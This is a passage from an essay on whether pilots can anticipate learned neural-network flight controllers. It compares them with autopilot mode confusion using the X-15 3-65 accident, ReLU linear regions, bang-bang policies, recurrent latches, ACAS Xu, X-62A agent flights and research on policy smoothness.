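The pilot has a false belief about something inside the controller, and the panel gives him no way to correct it, so his forecast is wrong. This also meets the test for a hidden mode, because estimates of 60 and 90 tonnes look the same on the panel but lead to different responses, and the test doesn't require discrete states.

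Still, the surprise differs from mode confusion because the size of the pilot's error scales with the size of his mistake. If the estimate is a tenth higher than he assumes, the largest gap is about 75 feet, and he may never notice it. With mode confusion, the error does not scale this way. A pilot who thinks vertical speed mode will continue is 1,450 feet off after two minutes, and his error keeps growing.

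A mode changes at a particular instant, so a display can flash when it happens. A weight estimate may instead drift over an hour, which leaves the designer no natural moment to announce the change, although it also means the pilot has no announcement to miss.

These differences hold only if the policy's behavior changes gradually with weight. Suppose that in training the policy often stalled in steep climbs when its weight estimate was above 85 tonnes, and that it now stops climbing at 25,000 feet whenever the estimate is that high. An aircraft estimated at 84 tonnes would continue to 27,000 feet, while one estimated at 86 tonnes would stop at 25,000. A pilot who is wrong about the weight is then in the same position as a pilot who is wrong about the mode.

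The premise that nothing else acts as a mode therefore fails for any policy whose action depends strongly on something the pilot can't see. It can hold when the panel shows all the important inputs, but the pilot still has to know how the action depends on them, and many pilots lacked that kind of knowledge about modes.

### X-15 flight 3-65

The X-15 flight of 15 November 1967 probably involved both a misread mode and an unseen change in a continuous quantity. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft released in the air from a B-52 bomber. The third of the three built had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, which adjusted itself as the aircraft flew. That aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only aerospace accident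 to involve the loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The MH-96 adjusted its gains. A gain is the amount by which a control surface moves for a given input. The turning effect of a surface depends on the gain *K* and on the dynamic pressure *q*, which is the force of the oncoming air:

turning effect ∝ K × q, where q = ½ × air density × speed²

As the X-15 climbed into thin air, *q* fell and the control surfaces had less effect. To keep the response steady, the gain has to rise tenfold when *q* falls to a tenth of its value. The pilot selected the gains on the first two X-15s, but on the third the MH-96 set them automatically, as Barshi, Statler and Orr explain in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The MH-96 also switched on and off the reaction controls, small thrusters that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for the surfaces to work.

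Engineers wrote the rule by which the MH-96 changed its gains, so it was not a learned policy. But it resembles the policy with the unseen weight, because the aircraft's response to the stick depended on a continuously varying number inside the controller.

The third aircraft also had its own display panel. Its main attitude instrument, which showed the aircraft's orientation, had a normal mode and a precision mode on the same dial. The pilot used the normal mode most of the time and the precision mode only occasionally, for exact pointing tasks. The instrument had a switch for selecting the mode and an indicator light for the precision mode.

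One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. Six seconds after he noticed the lights, he switched the attitude instrument to precision mode. He then rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began drifting slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation, and ground control kept telling him that he looked good.

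At 10:33:05 Adams changed to the left-hand stick, which controlled the thrusters directly. Barshi and colleagues think that from then on he probably reacted to the attitude instrument as if it were in its normal mode, though it was in precision mode. He did not correct the drift of the nose. He also appears to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96, as he should have when he changed sticks. If so, he mistook the mode of the display and overlooked that the control system was still engaged, and both the mode and the engagement were discrete states.

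Thirty-four seconds later he said that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA systems analysis, places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself, and drove the control surfaces back and forth between the ends of their travel at full speed. Engineers knew that the system tended to do this when its gains were at or near their maximum. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

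Adams had the malfunction lights and knew that the dampers had dropped out, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that he had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance and was very likely unable to recognise the control problems. They blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert him, and they think he could very likely have recovered if the controllers had aborted the mission at the first signs of trouble. They found no evidence for the popular alternative explanation that spatial disorientation had degraded his flying during the boost or the experiments.

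The case that Adams misread the display is therefore quite good, although it rests on how well his stick movements fit one reading of the dial. It is harder to judge whether he failed to anticipate the gains, because an electrical fault caused much of the trouble, and a correct forecast would have been of little use to him once the surfaces began to oscillate. The accident does show how the two hazards can combine. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillations, so an oversight about whether the system was on or off exposed the aircraft to a gain that Adams wasn't controlling.

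### How short the description is

The argument against removing modes also has problems, starting with its claim that modes give pilots a compact description of the automation. Javaux (2005), in *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains*, counts about 20 autopilot modes on the Boeing 737, 42 on the Airbus A340 and 44 on the A380. A person can learn 44 names, but the rules for moving between modes are harder to learn. A NASA study described by Aviation Today found 289 rules for transitions between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, and fewer than half of them appeared in the pilots' training material.

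Pilots fill the gaps with simpler rules of their own. Boorman and Mumaw reported that some pilots wrongly think every mode that follows the programmed vertical route takes its altitude targets from the flight plan. Such simplifications can work for years and then fail. In one of Sarter and Woods's simulator studies, Airbus A320 pilots had to abandon a landing from below 100 feet. Above that height, pushing the thrust lever to its go-around position selects an autothrottle mode, but below it the autothrottle disconnects and the same position commands full thrust. Only one of the 18 pilots flew the manoeuvre without exceeding the flap speed limit, and he did it by disconnecting all the automation and flying by hand.

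So modes give a compact description of ordinary flight, but not of everything the automation does. A learned policy's ordinary flight may have an equally short description. For example, "it climbs to the selected altitude and stays there" covers most of what a pilot needs to predict in a routine climb, and it could be true of either kind of controller.

A controller with many inputs is not necessarily hard to anticipate, either. *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (2000) separates functional complexity from conceptual complexity, roughly how much a system does from how much its user has to understand. Conventional autopilots already vary their commands with airspeed, and pilots safely ignore this because it is hardly visible in the aircraft's path. The difficulty depends on how far the path departs from what a pilot who ignores an input would expect.

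Suppose a policy leveling off at 27,000 feet depends on ten quantities the pilot can't see, and each can shift the aircraft 75 feet above or below where he expects it. If the shifts are independent and add up, the typical total is 75 × √10, or about 240 feet. If all ten go the same way, it is 750 feet. The pilot could tolerate the first error and perhaps the second. But the calculation assumes that the effects are small and add up, and neither is guaranteed in a neural network.

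That leaves a narrower version of the argument against removal, and I find it harder to dismiss.

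## Switching inside controllers that have no named modes

According to the narrower argument, a learned policy may be easy to forecast in routine flight, but the pilot has nothing like a list of modes to show where the routine ends. This would matter less if learned policies had discrete states, because engineers could find, name and display them. Discrete states would also weaken the case for removing modes, which depends on learned policies having no such states.

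Taken literally, that assumption is false for the commonest kind of neural network.

### A level-off in four units

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. So a unit is either on or off. As long as no unit changes state, the whole network only multiplies and adds, and its action is a linear function of its inputs. The situations that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region, and within region r

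action = W_r x + b_r

Here x is the list of inputs, W_r holds a multiplier for each input, and b_r is a constant. Each region has its own W and b, so the network is made up of linear rules, one for each region.

Four units can fly the simplified level-off to 27,000 feet. Let h be the height still to climb, in thousands of feet, and v the climb rate, in thousands of feet per minute. The units are:

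- u₁ = max(0, h)
- u₂ = max(0, h − 2)
- u₃ = max(0, v)
- u₄ = max(0, −v)

The action is a correction to the climb rate, u₁ − u₂ − u₃ + u₄. At 24,000 feet and 2,000 feet per minute, the units give 3, 1, 2 and 0, so the correction is zero and the climb continues. At 26,000 feet and the same rate they give 1, 0, 2 and 0. The correction is −1, which takes 1,000 feet per minute off the climb. Three rules cover every case:

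| Altitude | Correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25,000 feet | 2 − v | Holds a climb of 2,000 feet per minute |
| 25,000 to 27,000 feet | h − v | Eases the climb off towards 27,000 feet |
| Above 27,000 feet | −v | Levels the aircraft where it is |

With x = (h, v), the first rule has W = (0, −1) and b = 2, which makes it vertical speed mode. The second has W = (1, −1) and b = 0, which makes it altitude capture. The handover is still at 25,000 feet.

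Many conventional controllers could be converted to networks in the same way. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves that a ReLU network can exactly reproduce any continuous controller made of finitely many linear rules. Rushby's autopilot doesn't qualify, because its response jumps. An engineer could therefore replace such a controller with a network without changing how the aircraft behaves, and the network would still contain the old modes, but without their names. However, I built my example network by hand, and there is no particular reason to expect training to put a border at 25,000 feet.

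When the aircraft goes from climbing to descending, the last two units switch, u₃ off and u₄ on, but the rule stays the same because their combined contribution is always −v. The network therefore has six patterns of on and off units but only three rules. Counting each pattern as a separate rule would put a border at level flight, where the rule doesn't change.

### Patchworks that engineers design on purpose

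Flight control engineers already piece together linear rules in a method called gain scheduling. As Bernhardsson and Åström describe it in *Gain Scheduling*, the engineer picks a few variables that reflect how the aircraft's dynamics change, such as Mach number and dynamic pressure, and designs a linear controller for each of several flight conditions. In flight, the current values of those variables determine which gains apply.

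Pilots can ignore these changes of rule because engineers schedule the gains to keep the aircraft's response to the stick about the same. Crossing from one linear rule to another therefore matters to the operator only if it changes what the operator should expect.

The regions of a learned network can do a similar job to gain scheduling. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) treats them as natural templates for the feedback gains of a four-legged robot, since training within one region amounts to fitting a linear rule. But in gain scheduling, an engineer chooses the variables and conditions that determine which rule applies, and can write them down. In a ReLU network, the borders between regions come from training, and any input may help determine the rule.

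### Counting the regions

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were apparently the first to measure these regions in detail in trained policies. They trained networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four layers, to move four simulated bodies: a cheetah-like runner, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a swimmer. They trained each network five times from different random starts. Then they traced the body's path through the space of possible inputs, computed the exact points where a unit switched on or off, and divided the number of these points by the length of the path and the number of units.

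Cohan and colleagues found that training packs regions only slightly more tightly along the paths a policy uses most, where tighter packing would allow finer control. The density of regions along the finished policy's path rose by about 50% during training. Density fell along the path that the policy was producing at each stage, because the body learned to travel further and its path grew longer. Paths made by random actions had densities in the same range. Training seems mostly to adjust the rules in regions that are spaced fairly evenly, and doesn't seem to add much detail where the policy operates.

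These results come mainly from repetitive gaits, although a simulated lunar lander showed a similar rise along the final path. In the same study, networks trained to imitate the finished runners scored about as well, yet their region densities were much lower and showed no general rise. Their different initial weights may account for some of the gap. Still, if two policies can do a task equally well with very different numbers of regions, the count is a poor guide to how hard either one is to predict.

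The regions are also too numerous to serve as modes. Cohan and colleagues counted the borders along straight lines through the input space, and their results agree with earlier work that found about one border per unit. A line through the input space of a 192-unit network, which is small by current standards, would cross nearly 200 borders, whereas the A380's autopilot has 44 modes. The problem gets worse in larger networks. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) explain in *REALM* that almost every input to a trained network may produce its own pattern of on and off units, so a rule identified for one case may be of little use for the next.

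Neighbouring regions are also too alike to treat as modes. Two regions that share a border usually differ in the state of one unit, which changes the multipliers slightly, and both rules give the same action at the border. A panel light that flashed at every crossing would flash almost constantly, mostly for changes that no pilot could see in the aircraft's path.

Engineers can merge similar regions into a few larger ones. Cheng and colleagues do this for networks that classify images and tables of data. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, fitted linear rules to learned control policies. They needed 13 rules for steering a point around a pit to a goal, and 32 for rocking a toy car out of a valley. The car's rules scored about as well as the network, but the point's rules scored worse on average and let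 it fall into the pit from several places. Each task had only two inputs, yet Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between regions are difficult to interpret. The toy car has nearly as many rules as an A380 has modes, and its rules have no names to suggest what they do.

Linear regions refute the literal claim that a learned policy has no discrete states. But they don't support either side of the argument, because a pilot can't confuse one region with another or use the regions to predict what the controller will do.

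Some networks may come closer to having real modes. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which networks that lost linear regions during training became nearly piecewise constant, with output that stays flat over wide areas and changes steeply between them. To an operator, a controller that behaved this way would look much like one switching between modes.

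### Full force one way, then the other

Reinforcement learning often produces this kind of switching in control tasks. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) examined policies that could apply any force between −1 and +1. On several simulated tasks, the trained policies mostly applied forces at or near the two extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control. Policies trained to choose only −1 or +1 generally scored about as well as those with the full range, across four training algorithms.

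In one task, the cart-pole, a cart must swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. A policy with graded actions did this in two phases, pushing at full force until the pole was up and then balancing it with pushes close to zero. The designers had not divided the task this way.

Optimal control theory, the mathematics of finding the best possible controller, predicts when extreme actions will appear. Suppose that the push *a* affects the motion in direct proportion to its size, and let *q* be the value of a small extra push in the positive direction, measured in future reward. The best push is then the one that makes q × a, minus whatever the push costs, as large as possible. Seyde and colleagues consider three kinds of cost:

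| Cost of a push | Best push |
|---|---|
| None | +1 if q is positive, −1 if q is negative |
| Its size, \|a\| | +1 if q is above 1, −1 if q is below −1, otherwise 0 |
| Its square, a² | q/2, limited to between −1 and +1 |

With no penalty on the action *a*, q × a is a straight line in *a*, so it is highest at one end of the allowed range. A controller should therefore switch between extremes when the reward depends only on the body's position or speed. If *q* stays at exactly zero for a while, maximizing q × a doesn't determine the best push. A squared penalty on the action gives graded actions, though large values of *q* still produce full force.

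The reward for the cart-pole task includes a squared penalty, which could explain the task's two phases. While the pole hangs down, *q* may be large and the push reaches its limit. Near upright, both are small. The same formula covers both phases, so a policy can seem to have two modes without containing a switch. An onlooker could still name the phases and easily tell from the pole's angle which one was under way.

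Designers have some control over this switching. When Seyde and colleagues penalized large or abrupt actions, a four-legged runner moved its joints more gently, but it scored lower on the original task and its gait became only slightly more robust. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) points out that extreme actions can waste energy and wear out the hardware. A newer method, *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026), starts with only the two extremes and adds finer actions where they appear useful.

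Seyde and colleagues also tested policies with noisy, delayed and missing sensor data, and the extreme ones held up about as well as the graded ones. One reason, they suggest, may be that the body's own dynamics smooth out the jumps. If so, extreme switching may do little harm to forecasts of the machine's path, but it makes the next push hard to forecast because the forecaster has to predict when the controller will switch.

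Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, studied a task that isolates the timing problem. A frictionless cart has to reach a target and stop there as quickly as possible. The best solution is full thrust towards the target and then, after a single switch, full thrust the other way. If the cart starts at rest one unit away, with a top acceleration of one unit per second squared, it should speed up for one second and brake for one second. The switch comes when

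distance left = speed² / 2

which is halfway, at 0.5. If the cart is already moving towards the target at half a unit per second, the switch comes earlier, with 0.56 left. So an onlooker who learns from standing starts that the cart brakes halfway will be wrong on the next run. The rule is short, but position alone isn't enough to apply it.

A standard training algorithm came within a few percent of the best possible time. Only about a third of the trained cart's pushes were at 90% of full force or more, so the switch was softer than the ideal one. When Shamass changed the algorithm to favor extreme pushes, 99% of pushes were extreme, but the cart reached the target in only 2% of trials. He concludes that the switch is the hard part. It is also the hard part for an operator, who can easily see that the cart is speeding up but needs to know when it will start to brake. This was a small study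 by one researcher, and the task has a known best solution. A learned policy for a real vehicle may have many such switching points and no known formula for them.

### Memory

The policies so far have no memory. A recurrent policy carries some numbers, its memory *m*, from one moment to the next:

(action, new m) = π(s, m)

Designers might use a controller's memory to estimate wind from the last half-minute of flight. This makes the controller harder for the operator to anticipate, because the same instrument readings can now lead to different responses.

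How long that lasts depends on what training has made of the memory. Suppose a unit stores one number between 0 and 1 and updates it every second, where e is 1 during a severe jolt and 0 otherwise. One possible update is

new m = 0.9m + 0.1e

The effect of a jolt then shrinks by a tenth every second, and after 22 seconds less than a tenth of it is left. A pilot who waits a little will see the usual behaviour again. Another possible update is

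new m = 2m − 0.4 + e, limited to between 0 and 1

In calm air, m stays at 0 if it starts there. One second of jolting raises it to 0.6, after which it rises by itself to 0.8 and then to 1, where it stays. If the aircraft levels off more gently when m is 1, one jolt early in a flight changes every later level-off, and the panel looks the same before and after.

This second unit meets the strictest definition of a hidden mode, including a truly discrete state. It is easy to build, because two ReLUs can keep a number between 0 and 1. Cohan and colleagues' measurements don't show whether training often produces such latches, because they studied only networks without memory. A designer worried about latches can leave out the memory or show the pilot the stored numbers, though showing them would not help much in a typical recurrent network, which may store hundreds of numbers with no individual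 meaning.

### Smooth scores, sudden advice

Some learned controllers choose from a short list of actions, so their output has to jump from one action to another at some inputs. ACAS Xu is an FAA-sponsored collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers computed the best advice for a large grid of possible encounters and stored the results in tables of more than two gigabytes. Researchers at Stanford University then trained 45 small ReLU networks to replace the tables, using only a few megabytes.

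Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

The advice can change abruptly even though the scores change smoothly. In a made-up example, clear of conflict scores 10 − d, where d is the distance in thousands of feet, and weak left scores 4. At 6,010 feet, clear of conflict has the lower score, 3.99, so it is the advice. At 5,990 feet its score is 4.01, so the advice is weak left, a turn at 1.5 degrees per second. An aircraft that follows that advice for 20 seconds turns 30 degrees because of a 20-foot difference in distance.

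The remote pilot sees the name of each advisory when the system issues it, so confusion about the current advice is unlikely. But the display doesn't show how near the aircraft is to the border where the advice will change. Designers could show the gap between the lowest and second-lowest scores, which would work a bit like the annunciation of an armed mode.

ACAS Xu also has discrete states behind its scores. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible previous advisories. The same encounter can therefore produce different advice depending on the previous advisory. This form of memory is fairly harmless because the pilot has just seen that advisory. The system also switches networks when the time value changes, but the advisories don't indicate that switch.

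Engineers can search these networks for bad advice, much as they search mode logic with a model checker. Reluplex, a solver Stanford researchers published in 2017, uses the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. It can prove, for example, that a network never returns "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, closing, and within a stated range of distances. The designer learns from such a proof where the borders between advisories cannot be, but a remote pilot still can't see where they are.

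### The modes that designers put back

Designers usually surround a learned policy with discrete states, whatever its internal structure. The simplest is a switch that turns the policy on and off. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, with learned agents at the controls. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes dogfights in which the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agents independently but never had to during the dogfights, so the agents stayed within limits that the pilots accepted. This doesn't show that the pilots foresaw the manoeuvres, because a pilot can be surprised by a manoeuvre and still let it continue.

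With any kind of controller, an on/off switch is enough to let a pilot be wrong about whether the automation is flying. Adams probably made that error in his X-15.

A second addition is a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup controller when the learned policy seems about to do something unsafe. Suppose a monitor forecasts every second how far the aircraft will overshoot 27,000 feet, and switches to a conventional level-off law if the forecast exceeds 300 feet. If it switched back at the same figure, the two controllers might trade places every few seconds, so the designer has it switch back only when the forecast drops below 100 feet. When the forecast is 200 feet, either controller may be flying the aircraft, depending on earlier forecasts. Unless the display shows which controller is active, the aircraft has a hidden mode, and the handover is an indirect mode transition like those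 that surprised the pilots Sarter and Woods studied.

Switching between a learned policy and its backup controller poses a much smaller problem than a full set of autopilot modes does. There are only two states, engineers can specify the condition for switching, and the handover happens at a definite moment that a display can show. The backup may also be easier to predict than the learned policy. But pilots will rarely see a handover, and when they do, the aircraft will already be close to a limit. A pilot with hundreds of hours of experience with the learned policy then has to predict a controller she has hardly ever watched.

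Learned driving systems have also brought back named settings. Tesla's supervised driving software lets the driver pick a speed profile, such as Chill, Standard or Hurry, which affects how fast the car goes and how readily it changes lanes. One way to build this is to make the profile p an extra input, so that action = π(s, p). The profile is a mode by any reasonable definition, because it is a discrete setting that changes how the car responds to the same traffic. A driver who forgets which profile is active, or borrows a car that someone else has set up, can mispredict what the car will do for the same reason Degani did on his exit ramp.

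Profile names are also less specific than autopilot mode names. A manual can state how vertical speed mode sets the pitch command. "Hurry" describes a tendency, so a driver who knows that it is active still can't tell whether the car will overtake the next truck. Retraining can also change what a profile does without changing its name.

The X-62A crews had a similar experience with a more carefully prepared set of choices. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, they started with dozens of agents, narrowed them down in increasingly realistic simulations, and tested at least five in about half a dozen flights. The crew took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then tried to evade a simulated missile. Once it had dodged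 the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits, the crew took back control.

This procedure guards against several mode errors because the crew deliberately choose the agent in advance and know which conditions will end its control. They could still load the wrong one of the five agents, as a pilot can set the wrong altitude, though nobody has reported that they did.

Knowing which agent was flying did not make its behaviour fully predictable. The students had watched the agents in a simulator beforehand, and Young Wu, a pilot on the project, said that in flight they mostly saw what they expected, such as a half roll followed by a pull. At times, though, an agent did something he wouldn't recognise as a traditional evasion technique. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A pilot watching the bank would have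 predicted a right turn. These are recollections from a handful of flights, and nobody asked the crews to record predictions beforehand, so they don't establish how often the agents surprised the crews. They do show that pilots who know which agent is flying and have watched it in a simulator can anticipate most of what it does and still fail to predict a violent manoeuvre.

A later version might leave out the "go" button. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* reports that OJ Sanchez, who runs the Lockheed Martin division involved, told reporters the pilot had nothing to do when the missile warning came in and the aircraft responded by itself, though on those flights the crew had already engaged the agent. Sanchez also described the manoeuvre as a possible feature in a suite of tools for pilots. An agent that waited in the background and took over at the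 warning would be an armed mode, and its pilots would need to know whether it was armed, what would trigger it and how to take back control.

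## Local smoothness, and small differences that grow over time

Pilots almost never meet exactly the same situation twice, but they can forecast what a controller will do by recalling a similar case and expecting a similar response. With a learned policy, this works only if similar situations lead to similar actions, a property called local smoothness. If the policy is smooth, a pilot could predict its actions from similar cases even though it has no modes.

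### Forecasting from a remembered case

A policy π is smooth with constant L if, for any two situations x and x′,

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input.

Suppose a learned policy is flying a climb, and L is 0.05 degrees of pitch command per knot of airspeed when all other inputs stay the same. The pilot has seen the policy command 3.0 degrees nose-up at 250 knots. At 256 knots, the command can differ by at most 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 degrees, so it must lie between 2.7 and 3.3 degrees. At 290 knots, the pilot can infer only that the command lies between 1.0 and 5.0 degrees, a range too wide to be much use as a forecast.

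Remembering more cases narrows the range. If the pilot has also seen 2.4 degrees at 270 knots, the command at 260 knots must lie between 2.5 and 2.9 degrees, because the first case allows 2.5 to 3.5 and the second allows 1.9 to 2.9. A pilot who has watched a smooth policy for a few hundred hours has many such cases to draw on.

A mode threshold violates the inequality. Suppose a conventional autopilot's overspeed protection raises the pitch command from 1 degree to 4 at 340 knots. Between 339.9 and 340.1 knots, the command changes by an average of 15 degrees per knot. Between 339.99 and 340.01, it changes by 150 degrees per knot. The ratio keeps growing as the two speeds get closer, so no L is large enough. A pilot who reasoned from cases just below 340 knots would be badly wrong just above it. But the threshold fits in one line of a manual, and a pilot who has learned it can forecast the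 command correctly on both sides.

A smooth policy might make the same change gradually, from 1 degree at 335 knots to 4 degrees at 345. A pilot who misjudges the speed by two knots would then be off by 0.6 degrees in her prediction. With the overspeed protection, the same misjudgment would leave her prediction either right or off by 3 degrees.

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, set by the linear region with the largest multipliers. In the four-unit level-off, for example, an extra 100 feet of height changes the correction by at most 100 feet per minute. But nothing in ordinary training keeps the multipliers small, and one steep region can make L too large to be a useful guide.

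*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes a global constant, which covers the whole input space, from local constants, which each cover one neighbourhood. The global constant has to cover even the regions where the policy responds most sharply. Near the stall, a policy may have to lower the nose by a full degree for each knot lost, so its global constant would be at least 1 degree per knot. With only that figure, a pilot who remembers 3.0 degrees at 250 knots could expect anything from −3 to 9 degrees at 256. A local constant of 0.05 narrows the range to between 2.7 and 3.3 degrees, but she has to know that she is in the region where it applies, which is a little like having to know the mode.

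The smoothness bound limits the size of a change but doesn't give its direction, which a pilot also needs. At 256 knots the nose might be 0.3 degrees higher than at 250 or 0.3 degrees lower, so she can't use L to predict whether the climb will steepen as the aircraft accelerates. With a conventional speed-holding mode she knows the direction at once, because the mode raises the nose when the aircraft is too fast.

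The distance |x − x′| also includes inputs the pilot can't see, such as the weight estimate in the earlier example, and the policy may respond strongly to those even if L per knot is small.

### Jitter that the aircraft filters out

A policy can also fail the smoothness test badly while the aircraft flies a steady path. Suppose the pitch command swings by one degree either way, and the flight path follows the command with a lag of T = 2 seconds. At a speed V, the aircraft's height then swings by about

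V × tan 1° / (ω √(1 + ω²T²)), where ω = 2π / period

At 250 knots (422 feet per second), a swing with a period of half a second moves the aircraft up and down by about 0.02 feet, or a quarter of an inch. A swing of the same size with a period of one minute moves it by about 69 feet. A pilot forecasting the height can ignore the rapid swings, just as they can ignore the constant corrections in gusty air.

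Most of the research uses a smoothness score that is most sensitive to rapid swings. The score breaks the sequence of actions into oscillations, multiplies the size of each by its frequency and averages the results, so a lower score means smoother actions. In the example, the half-second swing adds 120 times as much to the score as the one-minute swing but moves the aircraft about 3,000 times less. The score is useful to engineers concerned with wear and energy use, but it is a poor measure of how well a person could forecast the path.

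### How engineers make a policy smoother

The simplest method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. A penalty on successive actions has the form

w × |π(s) − π(s′)|²

where s is the present situation, s′ is the one that follows it and w sets how much smoothness counts against the task. A penalty on neighbouring inputs has the same form, but s′ is then any situation close to s, whether or not one leads to the other. Methods differ mainly in how they pick the neighbours. One from 2021, called CAPS, adds random noise to the present situation and also penalises changes between successive actions. Kwak and Hwang instead compare situations that could have followed from the same previous one, so that training uses only situations the vehicle really reaches.

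Other engineers build the limit into the network. LipsNet, for instance, calculates how steeply its output changes and rescales the output to keep the slope within bounds. This adds computation each time the controller acts. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, consider such designs a poor fit for robots with limited onboard computers. A penalty adds no computation once training ends, but it acts only on situations that come up in training and doesn't guarantee any particular L.

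Kobayashi and Yamanaka also found that a widely copied method didn't match the theory. The Lipschitz constant concerns the worst case, but the method averaged its penalty over many situations, so it kept smoothing places that were already smooth and did too little about the steep ones. Their revision gives more weight to the steepest cases, which is closer to what an operator would want, since a policy that is smooth on average can still surprise her where it is steep.

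Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that penalising differences between successive actions can also make a policy's actions more similar for neighbouring inputs. If two situations can both lead to the same next one, the penalty pulls the action in each towards the action in the next, and so pulls the two towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the penalty, before it is multiplied by its weight w. The proof doesn't show that nearby situations share next ones, which depends on the task. But in most of their tests, the resulting policies were about as insensitive to sensor noise as policies trained directly to act similarly on neighbouring inputs.

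### What the smoothing cost

The flight-control results come from a simulation at Delft University of Technology. In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, Li and van Kampen (2025) trained two very small networks, with seven hidden units each, to make a vehicle follow a commanded angle of attack, the angle at which its body meets the air. One network turned the error in that angle into a pitch-rate command, and the other turned that command into a control-surface movement. Both learned during the simulated flight and settled after about 15 seconds.

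Without a penalty, the networks learned to use nearly full commands for errors above about a tenth of a degree, much like the bang-bang policies that Seyde and colleagues examined. The surface command changed by an average of 0.28 degrees at each time step. Li and van Kampen then added a penalty on successive commands whose weight rose whenever the changes exceeded a set limit. They tried three rates of increase, and combined one of them with a filter that removes rapid changes. Afterwards they froze the networks and altered the vehicle's aerodynamics by up to 30% in seven scenarios:

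| Controller | Average change in surface command per step | Average error in angle of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 0.598° | 0.147° |
| Weak penalty with filter | 0.0024° | 0.077° |
| Moderate penalty | 0.0024° | 0.047° |
| Penalty that kept rising | 0.0022° | 0.277° |

Smoothing improved accuracy up to a point and then harmed it. The strictest penalty made the commands only about a tenth smoother than the moderate one did, but the error was six times as large because the controller responded too sluggishly to follow the manoeuvres. The weak penalty made the surface commands less smooth than no penalty did. Li and van Kampen also measured how strongly each network responded to its tracking error, which is a local Lipschitz constant for that input. Among the smoothed controllers, the more accurate ones responded more strongly.

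So the smallest L isn't the best, even for a controller whose only job is to follow a command. The test is limited, though. The vehicle weighs 204 kilograms, is 23 centimetres across and flies at 948 metres per second, so it is closer to a missile than to an airliner. The simulation covers only pitch, and its sensors have no noise.

Ahn and colleagues tested a smoothness penalty on five simulated robot tasks with two training algorithms. They penalised only changes between successive actions, and raised the penalty's weight gradually from zero so that the policy could first learn the task. The smoothness score, which is lower for smoother control, fell by 63% on average and by 91% for a four-legged runner. Of the six methods they compared on the three walking and hopping tasks, only theirs never lowered the average reward. A version of LipsNet halved the score of a one-legged hopper trained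 with one of the algorithms, but its average reward fell by 29%. Rewards varied a lot between training runs, so small differences in reward between methods mean little.

Kwak and Hwang report a similar trade-off. On the same hopper, their method cut the score by 90% and the average reward by 7%, while CAPS cut the score by 84% and the reward by 19%. Smoothing does not reduce performance on every task. A simulated robot arm that had to reach a target ended up nearer to it after smoothing, with an average error of 0.62 centimetres instead of 0.90.

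Ahn and colleagues then moved their arm policies from simulation to a real robot without further training. The arm had to hold its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. In simulation, the policies succeeded every time with or without smoothing. On the real arm, over 36 targets, the unsmoothed policy succeeded 8% of the time, CAPS 50% and their own method 72%. The unsmoothed arm swung about more than it had in simulation and couldn't stay near the target, so anyone who had watched it only in simulation would have wrongly predicted its behaviour. Here the jitter did affect the path, because an arm driven directly at its joints doesn't smooth out commands as well as a heavy aircraft does.

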